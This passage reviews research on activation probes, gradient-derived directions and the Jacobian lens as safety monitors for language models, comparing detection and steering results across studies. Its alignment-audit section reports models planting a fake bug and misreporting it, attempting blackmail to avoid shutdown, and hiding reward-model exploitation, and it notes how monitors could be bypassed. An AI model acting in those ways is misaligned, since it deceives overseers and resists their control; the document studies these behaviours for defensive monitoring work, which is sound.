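The choice between a supervised method and principal component analysis matters far more than the choice between an RFM and a linear probe. Linear artificial tomography (LAT), which uses the principal component of differences between examples, scores only 77.3% on HaluEval question answering with Llama-3.1-8B.

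For harmful, toxic and false content, the main measure is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of positive cases that set off an alarm). Accuracy is misleading on ToxicChat, a set of user prompts to chatbots, because few of the prompts are toxic. LAT with Llama-3.1-8B has 92.6% accuracy there, but an F1 score of only 0.16.

The next table compares the best of four methods that use an RFM at some stage with the best of four that use only linear or logistic regression. AgentHarm tests whether a monitor recognises harmful requests to AI agents, and TruthGen consists of true and false statements.

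| Dataset | Model | Best F1 with an RFM | Best F1 without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.815 | 0.798 | +0.017 |
| AgentHarm | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.850 | 0.825 | +0.025 |
| AgentHarm | Gemma-2-9B | 0.788 | 0.759 | +0.029 |
| ToxicChat | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.729 | 0.687 | +0.042 |
| ToxicChat | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.751 | 0.754 | −0.003 |
| ToxicChat | Gemma-2-9B | 0.705 | 0.710 | −0.005 |
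| TruthGen | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.890 | 0.887 | +0.003 |
| TruthGen | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.909 | 0.907 | +0.002 |
| TruthGen | Gemma-2-9B | 0.888 | 0.885 | +0.003 |

The gains on AgentHarm are consistent across the three models, but the paper gives no standard errors for that dataset. The differences can be much larger when each method uses only its best layer. With Llama-3.3-70B on AgentHarm, the best RFM layer scores 0.850 and the best logistic regression layer scores 0.731. Combining layers with linear regression closes most of that gap without any nonlinear classifier. On TruthGen, every difference is smaller than the standard errors.

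The largest gain in the table is on ToxicChat with Llama-3.1-8B, where the winning method takes its layer directions from linear regression rather than AGOP and uses an RFM only to combine the scores. At a single layer, RFM has a lower F1 score on ToxicChat than linear regression in all three models (0.566 against 0.648, 0.686 against 0.734, and 0.627 against 0.672).

The baselines could also have been stronger. Beaglehole and colleagues tried 30 combinations of bandwidth and ridge for the RFM and 11 penalties for linear regression, but left logistic regression at its software package's default settings. They fitted all the concept directions without an intercept, the constant b in a probe's formula, because this gave better steering. Their detection tables also omit the mean difference, which is among the best methods for detecting concepts in *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering and concept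 detection on two Gemma models.

The RFM monitors also beat GPT-4o, used as a judge, on most of these tests. On the same HaluEval questions and answers, GPT-4o was right 65.2% of the time. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its result is a poor guide to how well current models would do.

These results support a small advantage over linear probes on some datasets and none on others. An operator would also need to know how many harmful cases each monitor catches at a low false-positive rate, which can't be calculated from accuracy or F1 scores.

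### Comparison with fine-tuned directions

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) compared RFM directions with directions learned during fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task. Three of the four authors also wrote the earlier paper, so this is not an independent test of RFMs. The fine-tuning methods were LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the model's weights, and ReFT, which makes similar adjustments to its activations. In their simplest form, both learn one direction per layer.

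The comparison covered 11 tasks, such as distinguishing requests for C++ code from requests for Python code. For each direction, Hsu and colleagues computed its dot product with the last token's activation and fitted a linear classifier to that single number. They used up to 100 prompts for fitting and up to 100 others for testing. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over all tasks and layers, with the accuracy at the best layer for each task in brackets. Guessing would give about 50%.

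| Model | RFM | LoRA | ReFT | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 93.0 (97.9) | 69.8 (89.6) | 68.2 (88.8) | 65.8 (86.9) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.1 (98.9) | 70.6 (94.9) | 68.9 (94.6) | 66.4 (92.4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.1 (99.1) | 71.9 (93.3) | 68.8 (93.2) | 66.5 (90.1) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2 (99.4) | 74.4 (97.4) | 73.8 (96.2) | 68.4 (94.8) |

The RFM had a large advantage in this test. It was trained on up to 200 prompts labeled for the concept the monitor had to detect, while LoRA and ReFT were trained on ten examples of the desired output, without those labels. Many of the tasks were also easy, since even a random direction reached 87–95% at the best layer. Accuracy was lower on the tasks closest to safety monitoring. Averaged over layers, RFM directions reached 80–86% on ToxicChat and 79–92% on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests and harmless counterparts. The table doesn't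 include a linear probe, so it provides no evidence that the nonlinear fit helps.

The comparison illustrates the difference between predicting a label and changing an output. Fine-tuning adjusts a direction using derivatives that pass back through the model's later layers, so it favours directions that make the desired output more likely. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the task was to make the models reason step by step without being told to. LoRA raised the success rate of the three larger models from 24–34% to 76–98%. The average absolute cosine between the LoRA and RFM directions was only 0.01 to 0.02, about what two random vectors with this many dimensions would give.

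Hsu and colleagues compared RFMs with linear methods for steering. When they added each direction at a fixed strength, the mean difference worked best on two models and logistic regression on the other two. They then trained a second vector at each layer to set the strength based on the current activation. With this adjustment, RFM directions worked best on three models and tied with logistic regression on the fourth.

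The adjustment also made random directions far more effective. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average success rate with random directions rose from 32% to 72%, while the rate with RFM directions rose from 65% to 87%. Much of the effect can come from the learned strengths, so success with this kind of steering is weak evidence that a direction represents the concept.

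## Gradients of the model's own output for a chosen behaviour

To compute a model-gradient direction, the researcher first chooses an output that can represent the behaviour. For refusal, this could be the logit of "Sorry" as the first word of the answer minus the logit of "Sure". The researcher then differentiates this output, usually by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output back towards the input. One backward pass gives the gradient at every layer and token position, and takes about as much arithmetic as running the model on the prompt.

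At the last layer, the gradient hardly depends on the prompt. Apart from a final rescaling, each logit is the dot product of the activation with a fixed vector u for that token, so the gradient of the logit difference is u(Sorry) − u(Sure). At an earlier layer it is

g = Jᵀ(u(Sorry) − u(Sure))

where J is the Jacobian of the last layer's activation with respect to the earlier one. Because the layers in between are nonlinear, J differs from prompt to prompt, and so does g. (The Jacobian lens, covered in the next section, averages J itself over many texts.)

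Another common choice of output is the loss on a target word, which is the negative logarithm of the word's probability. The gradient of the loss points towards making the word less likely, so steering towards the word means moving the opposite way. A word's probability depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary, but for two words in the same context the shared part cancels:

loss(she) − loss(he) = logit(he) − logit(she)

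Subtracting one loss gradient from the other therefore gives the gradient of a logit difference.

Both methods need a word that stands for the behaviour. "Sorry" is a reasonable choice for refusal, although models also refuse without using it. Deception has no such word, because the same answer, such as "Paris", can be true for one question and a lie for another.

### The average gradient and the average outer product

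Each prompt gives its own gradient, and the simplest way to combine them is to average them. This works if the gradients mostly agree, but it can fail completely if the model uses the same information in opposite ways on different prompts.

Suppose a model answers "Yes" or "No" to one of two questions about a request: "Is it harmful?" or "Is it safe?" One activation coordinate, a, represents harmfulness, and the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" is

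y = c × a

where c is +1 for the first question and −1 for the second. The model gets c from another part of the prompt, so the derivative of y with respect to a is just c. With a second coordinate b that has no effect, the gradient is (1, 0) for one question and (−1, 0) for the other. If the questions are equally common, the average gradient is (0, 0), although a decides every answer.

The average gradient outer product (AGOP) from the previous section, applied here to the model's own output, avoids the cancellation. Both gradients give the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so their average is the same matrix, and its top eigenvector lies along a. But an eigenvector has no fixed sign. Labels can settle the sign for detection, as before, yet neither sign steers both questions towards "Yes", because adding (1, 0) makes "Yes" more likely for one question and less likely for the other.

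A nonzero average gradient can still be misleading. If y = c × a + 0.3b, the average gradient is (0, 0.3), which points along the less important coordinate. The average outer product has 1 and 0.09 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its top eigenvector still lies along a.

The outer product gives long gradients too much influence because it squares their length. If 99 prompts have the gradient (1, 0) and one has (0, 20), the average gradient is (0.99, 0.2), close to the typical one. The average outer product has 0.99 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its top eigenvector points along the unusual prompt's gradient. Scaling every gradient to length 1 first prevents this.

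The two rules are related by an identity:

average outer product = (average gradient)(average gradient)ᵀ + covariance of the gradients

If the gradients agree closely, the covariance is small and both rules give nearly the same direction. A large difference between the rules' results is a sign that the model's response to the direction changes with context, or that a few prompts dominate.

### Attribution

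A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, but not whether the feature is present. Attribution accounts for both by multiplying the gradient by the activation. The first section's toy model refuses when a + 5c is above zero and ignores b. A harmful request has the activation (1, 1, 0) and the gradient is (1, 0, 5), so multiplying them coordinate by coordinate gives (1, 0, 0). The product is zero for b because its gradient is zero, and zero for c because c is zero on ordinary text. The only nonzero coordinate is a, which is the one that makes the model refuse this request.

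The result estimates how much the output would change if the feature were set to zero. Like any estimate from a gradient, it can be wrong for large changes. For f = xy at x = 3, y = 2, the attributions of x and y are both 6. Each is correct by itself, since setting either one to zero lowers f from 6 to 0. But they add up to 12, twice the effect of setting both to zero.

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, tested how well gradients predict such effects in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They added random vectors to its activations and measured the change in its loss. The size of the added vector predicted this change poorly, since the change could differ by a factor of up to 1,000 depending on the vector's direction. The gradient usually predicted it better, especially for small vectors and in later layers. From layer 3 onwards, the loss was also more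 sensitive along the difference between two real activations than along random directions. This suggests that, in GPT-2, the directions along which activations naturally vary overlap more than expected by chance with those that affect the output.

Olmo and colleagues used attribution to improve sparse autoencoders. An ordinary sparse autoencoder keeps the most active features, while theirs keeps features that are both active and influential, as measured by the gradient of the loss. When they steered GPT-2 with single features, these raised the probability of their associated words over five times as much, on average, as features from a comparable autoencoder. Most of the gain came from having fewer features with no effect. The autoencoder still learns its directions by reconstructing activations, and the gradient affects only which features it keeps for each token.

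Attribution gives a separate set of scores for each text, so it is better suited to choosing among existing directions than to producing a new one. A monitor could compute these scores live, but it would need a backward pass for each text.

### Directions found by gradient descent

A researcher can also search for the direction that works best, instead of averaging gradients at unmodified activations. The search starts with a random vector v and a loss that measures how well v controls the behaviour, for example by checking whether adding v makes the model refuse harmless requests. Gradient descent then adjusts v to reduce this loss. Because the search tests v at the strength at which it will be used, it can account for curvature that a single gradient misses.

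*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) extended this search from single directions to cones in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. A cone consists of every combination

λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … with no λ below zero

and the search looks for perpendicular vectors v₁, v₂ and so on such that every direction in the cone controls refusal. It found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models tested. There is therefore no single "refusal direction" for gradient descent to find, and searches from different starting points may return different ones. A monitor that uses only v₁ would miss movement along the others.

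Such a search does not favour directions along which activations naturally vary. In the toy model, it would return the gradient direction, (1, 0, 5), which lies mostly along the coordinate that never varies.

### Comparing activations with gradients

*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compares directions derived from activations with directions derived from the model's own gradients on the same data. It covers ten models, ranging from 70 million parameters (Pythia-70M) to 9 billion (Qwen-3.5-9B).

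Their examples are texts that stop just before a word that expresses the concept. One is a passage about a man called Carl whose next word is "he". They pair this word with an alternative, "she", and record one of three signals for each word:

- **Activation values:** the residual stream at the candidate word, after adding the word to the text.
- **Activation gradients:** the gradient of the loss on the candidate word, with respect to the residual stream at the position just before it.
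- **Parameter gradients:** the gradient of the same loss with respect to the weights in the model's layers.

They then subtract the alternative word's signal from the correct word's signal. For a two-way concept such as gender, they reverse the sign where "he" is correct, so that all the differences have the same orientation. With activation gradients, every difference is then the gradient of the same logit difference. Reversing the sign corrects for which word is right, but not for a model that uses the same coordinate in opposite ways, as in the Yes/No example.

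The study turns the differences into a direction in two ways. The first averages them, which for activation values gives the mean difference. The second trains a small network whose encoder compresses a signal to one number between −1 and 1 and whose decoder predicts the difference from that number. The encoder's output is the detection score, and the decoder supplies the direction for steering. The three signals and two ways of estimating a direction give six methods. None uses an average outer product, so the study can't show whether that would do better than the average gradient.

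The 15 tasks cover gender, emotion, race, religion, facts about cities, the language of a text, pronouns and five artificial puzzles, such as recalling which value belongs to a key. None involves deception, harm or refusal.

#### How they scored the methods

The detection score is the lowest of up to four numbers. Two are AUROCs, one for separating the concept from neutral texts and one for separating it from the most easily confused rival class, such as French when the concept is English. The others are the shares of neutral texts and of rival texts that set off no alarm, at thresholds chosen on validation data. This makes the score stricter than AUROC alone. For example, a method with AUROCs of 0.99 and 0.97 that raises false alarms on 20% of neutral texts scores at most 0.80.

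To score an intervention, Drechsel and Herbold add the direction to the activations at every token position before the target word. For parameter gradients, they change the weights instead. The score is the average of the rise in the target word's probability when they push towards the concept and the fall when they push away from it. If one push raises the probability from 20% to 50% and the other lowers it from 40% to 30%, the score is 20 percentage points. They try 31 strengths on validation data, from 0.00001 to 100,000, and accept only those that keep a measure of general language modelling at 99% or more of its original value. Without that limit, a push that badly damaged the model could count as a strong effect.

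#### Results

Activation values were better for detection and gradients for intervention. Over the ten tasks that allow two-way comparisons, the mean difference had an average detection score of about 96%, compared with 87% for the average activation gradient. The averages for individual models ranged from 93% to 99% for the mean difference and from 81% to 92% for the gradient. The next table gives the average intervention scores on the same tasks, in percentage points.

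| Model | Mean difference | Average activation gradient | Average parameter gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 4 | 16 | 13 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 7 | 8 | 17 |
| Mistral-7B | 13 | 20 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 5 | 22 | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 19 | 20 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 3 | 18 | 16 |

Across the ten models, the average activation gradient scores about 13 points and the mean difference about 6. The advantage is large in most of the bigger models but almost absent in Pythia-70M and Gemma-3-4B. Parameter gradients do about as well as activation gradients overall, so most of the benefit is available without changing the model's weights. A statistical comparison on two-way tasks detected no difference between the two kinds of gradient average.

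The encoder–decoder usually made detection worse and gave no consistent improvement in intervention. With activation gradients, its average intervention score on the two Gemma 3 models was only about 1 point. Features from existing sparse autoencoders had the lowest average intervention score of all the methods, 5 points.

Scores vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. These are the scores for Qwen-3.5-9B, the largest model, with detection in per cent and intervention in percentage points.

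| Task | Detection, mean difference | Detection, activation gradient | Intervention, mean difference | Intervention, activation gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 99.7 | 100.0 | 0.6 | 19.6 |
| Emotion | 77.1 | 92.0 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| Race | 95.9 | 94.2 | 0.9 | 18.7 |
| Religion | 97.1 | 96.4 | 1.2 | 12.6 |
| City's continent | 100.0 | 96.9 | 11.4 | 64.3 |
| City's country | 100.0 | 80.4 | 5.7 | 16.5 |
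| City's language | 98.7 | 85.3 | 8.3 | 33.3 |
| Language of the text | 98.9 | 59.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Singular or plural pronoun | 99.8 | 98.2 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| First, second or third person | 99.2 | 96.1 | 0.7 | 7.3 |

Much of the gap in detection comes from a few tasks, above all recognising the language of a text. The gradient does better on emotion in nine of the ten models. Emotion is one of the less clear-cut concepts in the set because many different words can express it. In that respect, it is more like harm or deception than pronouns are.

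#### The choice of layer

Drechsel and Herbold chose the layer for each averaging method by its detection score on validation data, then used the same layer for intervention. This procedure selected a single layer over a combination of all layers in 93% of cases.

Using the single best layer for detection, rather than all layers at once, raised the activation gradient's intervention score by 7.2 points on average and lowered the mean difference's by 2.8. With all layers, the activation gradient's advantage over the mean difference largely disappeared, although parameter gradients kept theirs. The twofold advantage therefore depends on choosing the layer by detection, which favours the activation gradient. Someone building a steering vector would choose the layer by how well it steers, and the study doesn't report how the methods compare under that choice.

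### Signals from different positions

The mean difference and the activation gradient also come from different positions in the text. Both versions of an example are identical before the word "he" or "she", so their activations there are the same and the difference is zero. Drechsel and Herbold therefore read activations at the candidate word. They can compute gradients one position earlier, because the loss specifies the candidate word without adding it to the text.

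This makes detection easier for the mean difference, which only has to respond to a word the model has just read. It makes intervention harder, because a push has to take effect before the word appears, and the direction comes from activations after it. Drechsel and Herbold acknowledge this asymmetry and test how much it matters with sparse autoencoders, whose features do not depend on the word pairs. Choosing features by their activity just before the word, instead of at the word, raised the average intervention score from 5.0 to 7.5 points and lowered detection in all ten models. They conclude that position may explain part of the gradients' advantage, but not all.

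That test is indirect because it changes how to select an existing feature, not how to compute a mean difference. The obstacle also comes from the paired design, not from activations in general. A passage about Carl and a passage about Maria have different activations before any pronoun appears, so a researcher could average the activations in each group at that position and subtract one mean from the other. This mean difference would be a fairer comparison for the gradient and closer to what a safety monitor needs, which is to recognise a harmful answer before the model writes it.

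### What the comparison leaves open for monitors

It would be easy to read these results as evidence that gradient-derived directions make poor monitors. But Drechsel and Herbold did not test them in the way that most monitors work. Each main method scores the same kind of signal that it was built from. For the average activation gradient d, the score of a new example is

cosine(d, gradient of the loss on the candidate word)

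and not the dot product of d with the activation. Computing it takes a backward pass and a candidate word, and a standard monitor uses neither.

The candidate word can supply much of the answer. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "she" and "he", p is the probability of "she", and g is the gradient of logit(she) − logit(he). Then

gradient of loss(she) = −(1 − p)g

gradient of loss(he) = p × g

If g points the same way in every context, the cosine with g is −1 for "she" and +1 for "he". Detection is perfect even if the activation contains no information about gender, because the researcher's choice of word sets the sign.

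A deployed monitor wouldn't have the next word in advance. It could use the same candidate, such as "Sorry", for every prompt, but in this simple case the cosine would be the same for every prompt. The gradient's length would still vary with p, but p is available without a backward pass. In a real model the direction of g also changes with context, and those changes may be informative, but the study doesn't isolate that information.

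Projecting activations onto d can succeed where scoring gradients fails. In the toy model, the gradient of a + 5c is (1, 0, 5) for every request, so comparing gradients can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The dot product of (1, 0, 5) with the activation is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, so the projection separates them perfectly.

It can also fail badly. If c varied on ordinary text with a standard deviation of 1, for reasons unrelated to harm, the two classes would still differ by 2 on average, but the standard deviation within each would be 5. By the formula in the second section, the AUROC would fall to about 0.61, while the mean difference would still separate the classes perfectly. We would have to test real activations to learn whether they are more like the first case or the second, because we can't infer this from a high or low score for comparing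 gradients.

The closest evidence in the study comes from ReFT-r1, a version of the ReFT method from the previous section. It learns a direction by gradient descent on the model's loss and scores activations along it. Drechsel and Herbold tested ReFT-r1 and a logistic probe on five models and eight tasks. The table shows averages over all 40 model-task combinations, with detection in per cent and intervention in percentage points.

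| Method | What it scores | Detection | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | Activations | 95.5 | 3.5 |
| Mean difference | Activations | 93.8 | 5.5 |
| Average activation gradient | Activation gradients | 87.7 | 12.5 |
| Average parameter gradient | Parameter gradients | 87.3 | 14.1 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations | 56.3 | 12.5 |

ReFT-r1 steers as well as the average activation gradient but is by far the worst detector. Similarly, in the comparison by Hsu and colleagues in the previous section, directions learned by fine-tuning were only slightly better than random directions at classifying activations. Both results fit the second case above, in which a direction strongly affects the output but is only weakly connected to natural differences between activations.

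They are not a clean test, however. Drechsel and Herbold note that ReFT-r1 isn't explicitly trained to reject rival classes, while their detection score depends on the worst result against any rival. A direction found by many steps of gradient descent can also differ from an average of gradients at unmodified activations. A direct test would project the same activations, at the same layer and position, onto both the average activation gradient and the mean difference, but this study did not include one.

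## The Jacobian lens: averaging the model's derivatives over many texts

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses a broad sample of ordinary text and covers every token in the vocabulary, whereas the previous section used chosen prompts and a single output. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a theory of consciousness in which many brain processes can read from a small shared store of information, but the results below don't depend on that comparison.

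### From Jacobians to one direction per token

The calculation starts from an activation h at one token position in a middle layer. A small change to h passes through the remaining layers, where attention also carries it to later positions, so it changes the final activation at the same position and every later one. For each of these positions, a Jacobian maps the change in h to the resulting change in the final activation.

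Gurnee and colleagues average these Jacobians over the starting positions, the present and later positions, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, which resemble the model's pretraining data. This gives one square matrix J per layer. They then combine J with the output matrix, whose rows are the fixed vectors u from the previous section:

lens direction for a token = Jᵀu(token)

Backpropagation handles one coordinate of the final activation at a time, so a model with 4,096 coordinates needs 4,096 backward passes per text. Each model needs this computation only once, and in the researchers' tests, ten texts were enough for the J-lens to outperform two older lenses, described below.

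Averaging cancels effects that point in opposite directions in different texts, as in the previous section's Yes/No example. Here the cancellation is intentional, because the J-lens is meant to capture an activation's general tendency to make the model produce a word.

To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by J, applies the model's usual normalisation and output matrix, and sorts the vocabulary by score. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at the middle layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the experiments, the lists are largely noise in the first third of the layers and mostly show the next token in the last few, so the useful range runs from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth.

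### A probe without labelled data

A single J-lens direction can serve as a probe. The researcher picks a word, such as "fraud", and takes the dot product of its direction with the activation. Computing the direction requires no examples of fraud, but the researcher still needs labelled examples to set a threshold and measure false alarms. Unlike a linear discriminant, a J-lens direction does not correct for noise that is correlated across activation coordinates.

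Gurnee and colleagues built a score of this kind for evaluation awareness, meaning internal signs that a model has recognised a situation as a test. The score is the average lens log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" minus the average for 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar". They compared it with a natural-language autoencoder, a trained system that describes an activation in words and reconstructs the activation from the description. On transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6, the score identified positions where the autoencoder's descriptions indicated unspoken evaluation awareness, with an AUROC of 0.85.

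This figure measures agreement between two interpretability tools, and either could be wrong. Other evidence supports the score, since rewriting test prompts to look like real use lowered it in all 11 sets of tests, significantly in eight. But only 10 of 16 evaluations scored above ordinary conversations with Claude, so a single threshold would work poorly across all 16. The word "fictional" can also become active in a conversation about novels.

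### Splitting a concept vector in two

Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of each mean-difference concept vector the lens directions could account for. They computed each vector by recording the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" followed by the concept, then subtracting the average activation for 100 other concepts.

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has coordinates, so a weighted sum of all the lens directions can usually produce any vector. The researchers therefore allow only a few directions at a time, with no negative weights, and call the set of vectors they can build this way the J-space. For this test they approximated each concept vector with 16 lens directions. This approximation, or J-space part, contained a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

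They then tested which part affects what the model reports. They prompted the model to think of an item in some category, such as a sport, and then name it. Suppose the model is about to answer "soccer". The researchers swap the activation's coordinates along the vectors for soccer and rugby and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If the coordinates were 5 and 1, they become 1 and 5. The swap succeeds if "rugby" moves from outside the ten most likely answers into the top five.

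Swapping pure lens vectors succeeded in 88% of trials. Swapping the J-space parts of the concept vectors succeeded in 59%, and swapping the remainders in 5%. The remainders' small effect also seems to pass through the J-space, because later layers can recompute the concept from the remainders and write it there. When the researchers held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values throughout the model, the success rate for swapping remainders fell to zero.

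This is strong evidence that the model relies on the J-space part when it names the concept. But all the swaps in this comparison were the same size, while the two parts of the original vector are not. The J-space part has 6.5% of the variance, so it is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector (√0.065 ≈ 0.25), and the remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-space part. The test therefore measures the effects of equally large changes, which can differ from what each part contributes at its natural size.

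Lens directions are computed from derivatives of the output, so their success at changing a reported word is also partly due to how they are constructed. A second experiment is more informative because the swapped concept is not the answer. Its prompts required an unstated intermediate step, such as working out "spider" before giving its number of legs. Swapping the vectors for spider and ant changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers averaged activations over different prompts that implied the same intermediate concept, subtracted the average over all the intermediates, and split the result using up to 25 lens directions.

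| | Naming an item | Reasoning through an unstated concept |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the J-space part | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| Success when swapping pure lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Success when swapping the J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Success when swapping the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The reasoning test required the new answer to become the model's first choice, so its success rates are not directly comparable with those for naming. The remainder's 28% is considerable, but most of that effect again disappears when the lens coordinates are fixed.

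The spider vector might also contain some of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check this, the researchers compared swapping intermediate concepts with swapping answers. Swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier in the layers, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate to compute the answer. The distinction may not always hold, because swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate on some prompts in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B.

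Neither experiment measured detection, so the remainder could still be the better evidence that a concept is present, even if changing it has little effect on the answer.

### Uses outside the J-space

The model can use the same information in other tasks without going through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the Spanish and French lens vectors. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the passage. They found the same pattern across eight passages.

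The word "Spanish" was on the lens's list in all four tasks, so its presence doesn't show that the current task depends on it. The model may also have information that the list doesn't show. When it continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them at about the right column, although no numbers appeared on the list. Swapping the numbers' lens vectors did not move the line breaks. When the prompt asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

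A further experiment compared the lens directly with a mean-difference probe. The researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, and did the same for properties such as tense and capitalisation. The instruction raised the lens score for the name of the imagined property by several standard deviations. The researchers also removed the J-space part from a probe for the property itself. The instruction moved this probe by no more than about one standard deviation, while text that had the property moved it by three to six. For example, a past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, but the word "past" stayed far down the lens's list.

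The two methods can therefore disagree even when both are working correctly. In a safety monitor, a mean difference may be better for detecting that a text has some property, and the J-lens for detecting that the model is ready to name or reason about that property. The researchers warn that sufficiently practised misbehaviour could bypass the J-space, and the lens might then miss it.

### Alignment audits

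Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to tests of unsafe behaviour. In one, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software, then planted a fake one and prepared to report it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared on the list at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" appeared before the model had written any word related to deception. In another, a tester gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, which the model ignored in its answer. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model processed the results, suggesting it had identified them as a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text from an outside source.

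The researchers tested whether the lens's directions affect behavior, using a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", so they removed the directions for these and related words from the middle layers. The share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0 of 180.

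Removing the directions may have caused this increase by stopping the model from recognising the test, or by making it less likely to write words like "fictional", whose absence then affected its later reasoning. The second explanation seems incomplete, because about 52 of the unmodified runs also never mentioned a test and none of them included blackmail. Either way, recognising the test was not the main reason for good behaviour, since the model still declined to blackmail in 93% of the modified runs.

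The lens also revealed signs of misbehaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into models. One model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 lens tokens even on unrelated prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", but not among those of a comparison model without this training. Such narrow training may keep its topic active in a model all the time, which would make the trained misbehaviour easier to detect than misbehaviour that developed during ordinary training.

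These audits show that the lens can suggest explanations an investigator might not have considered. They don't establish how often it would raise a false alarm. Measuring that requires the tests on labelled hidden behaviour covered in a later section.

### Derivatives and regression

The J-lens is one of several methods that turn a middle-layer activation into a list of tokens. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the output matrix directly to the activation, which amounts to setting J to the identity matrix. The tuned lens first applies a linear map and a constant shift, fitted at each layer so that the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible.

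Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts whose known intermediate concepts appeared in neither the input nor the predicted output. The J-lens ranked these concepts highest on every set. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets and large on the other four, and the tuned lens came last. On one prompt, the J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers, while the tuned lens listed the answer, "red", from 38% of the model's depth onwards. On the multi-step prompts, removing J-lens directions changed the output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions.

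A fitted map gives this result because it can learn to predict the results of later calculations. Suppose one activation coordinate stands for Mars and is either 0 or 2 in every text. Later layers pass it on and also add "red" with strength 1 whenever the coordinate is above 1. In a regression, "red" rises by 0.5 for each unit of Mars, so the fitted map lists both words for an activation that contains only Mars. The derivative of "red" with respect to Mars is zero at both 0 and 2, because a tiny change at either value doesn't cross the threshold, so the derivative includes only the direct effect on "Mars".

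The same property can also make a derivative miss an important effect. In this example, Mars causes the model to answer "red", but only through a change too large for the derivative to capture. If later layers responded gradually instead of switching at a threshold, the derivative would capture "red" too.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, use Stein's lemma to show that the average derivative equals the regression slope when activations follow a Gaussian distribution. For example, both equal 3 for the function x³ when x is a standard Gaussian. If x is instead −1 or +1 with equal probability, the average derivative is still 3 but the regression slope is 1. Real activations are far from Gaussian, with a few coordinates that take extremely large values.

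Stein's lemma also assumes that the output depends only on the activation being studied, but a transformer's output depends on activations at other positions too. Suppose the output is h + 3c, where c comes from another token, has the same variance as h and has a correlation of 0.8 with it. The derivative with respect to h is 1, but a regression on h alone gives a coefficient of 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4. This coefficient includes most of c's effect, even if h and c are both Gaussian.

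### The failed replication on GPT-2

An independent replication on two small models, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens. The main test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction. On GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested. On GPT-2 medium, it did worse at 22 of 23 layers and practically tied at the other. Increasing the number of texts from 30 to 150 barely changed the result on GPT-2 small. Leaving out the first tokens of each text improved the J-lens's ranks by up to 20 times in the early layers, but they were still worse than the logit lens's.

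The GPT-2 result is similar to what Gurnee and colleagues had found on Sonnet 4.5. By their measure of overall agreement with the model's next-token predictions, the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses through most of the network, and the tuned lens was the best. They don't consider this a defect, because a lens that shows the next token everywhere can hide the intermediate concepts.

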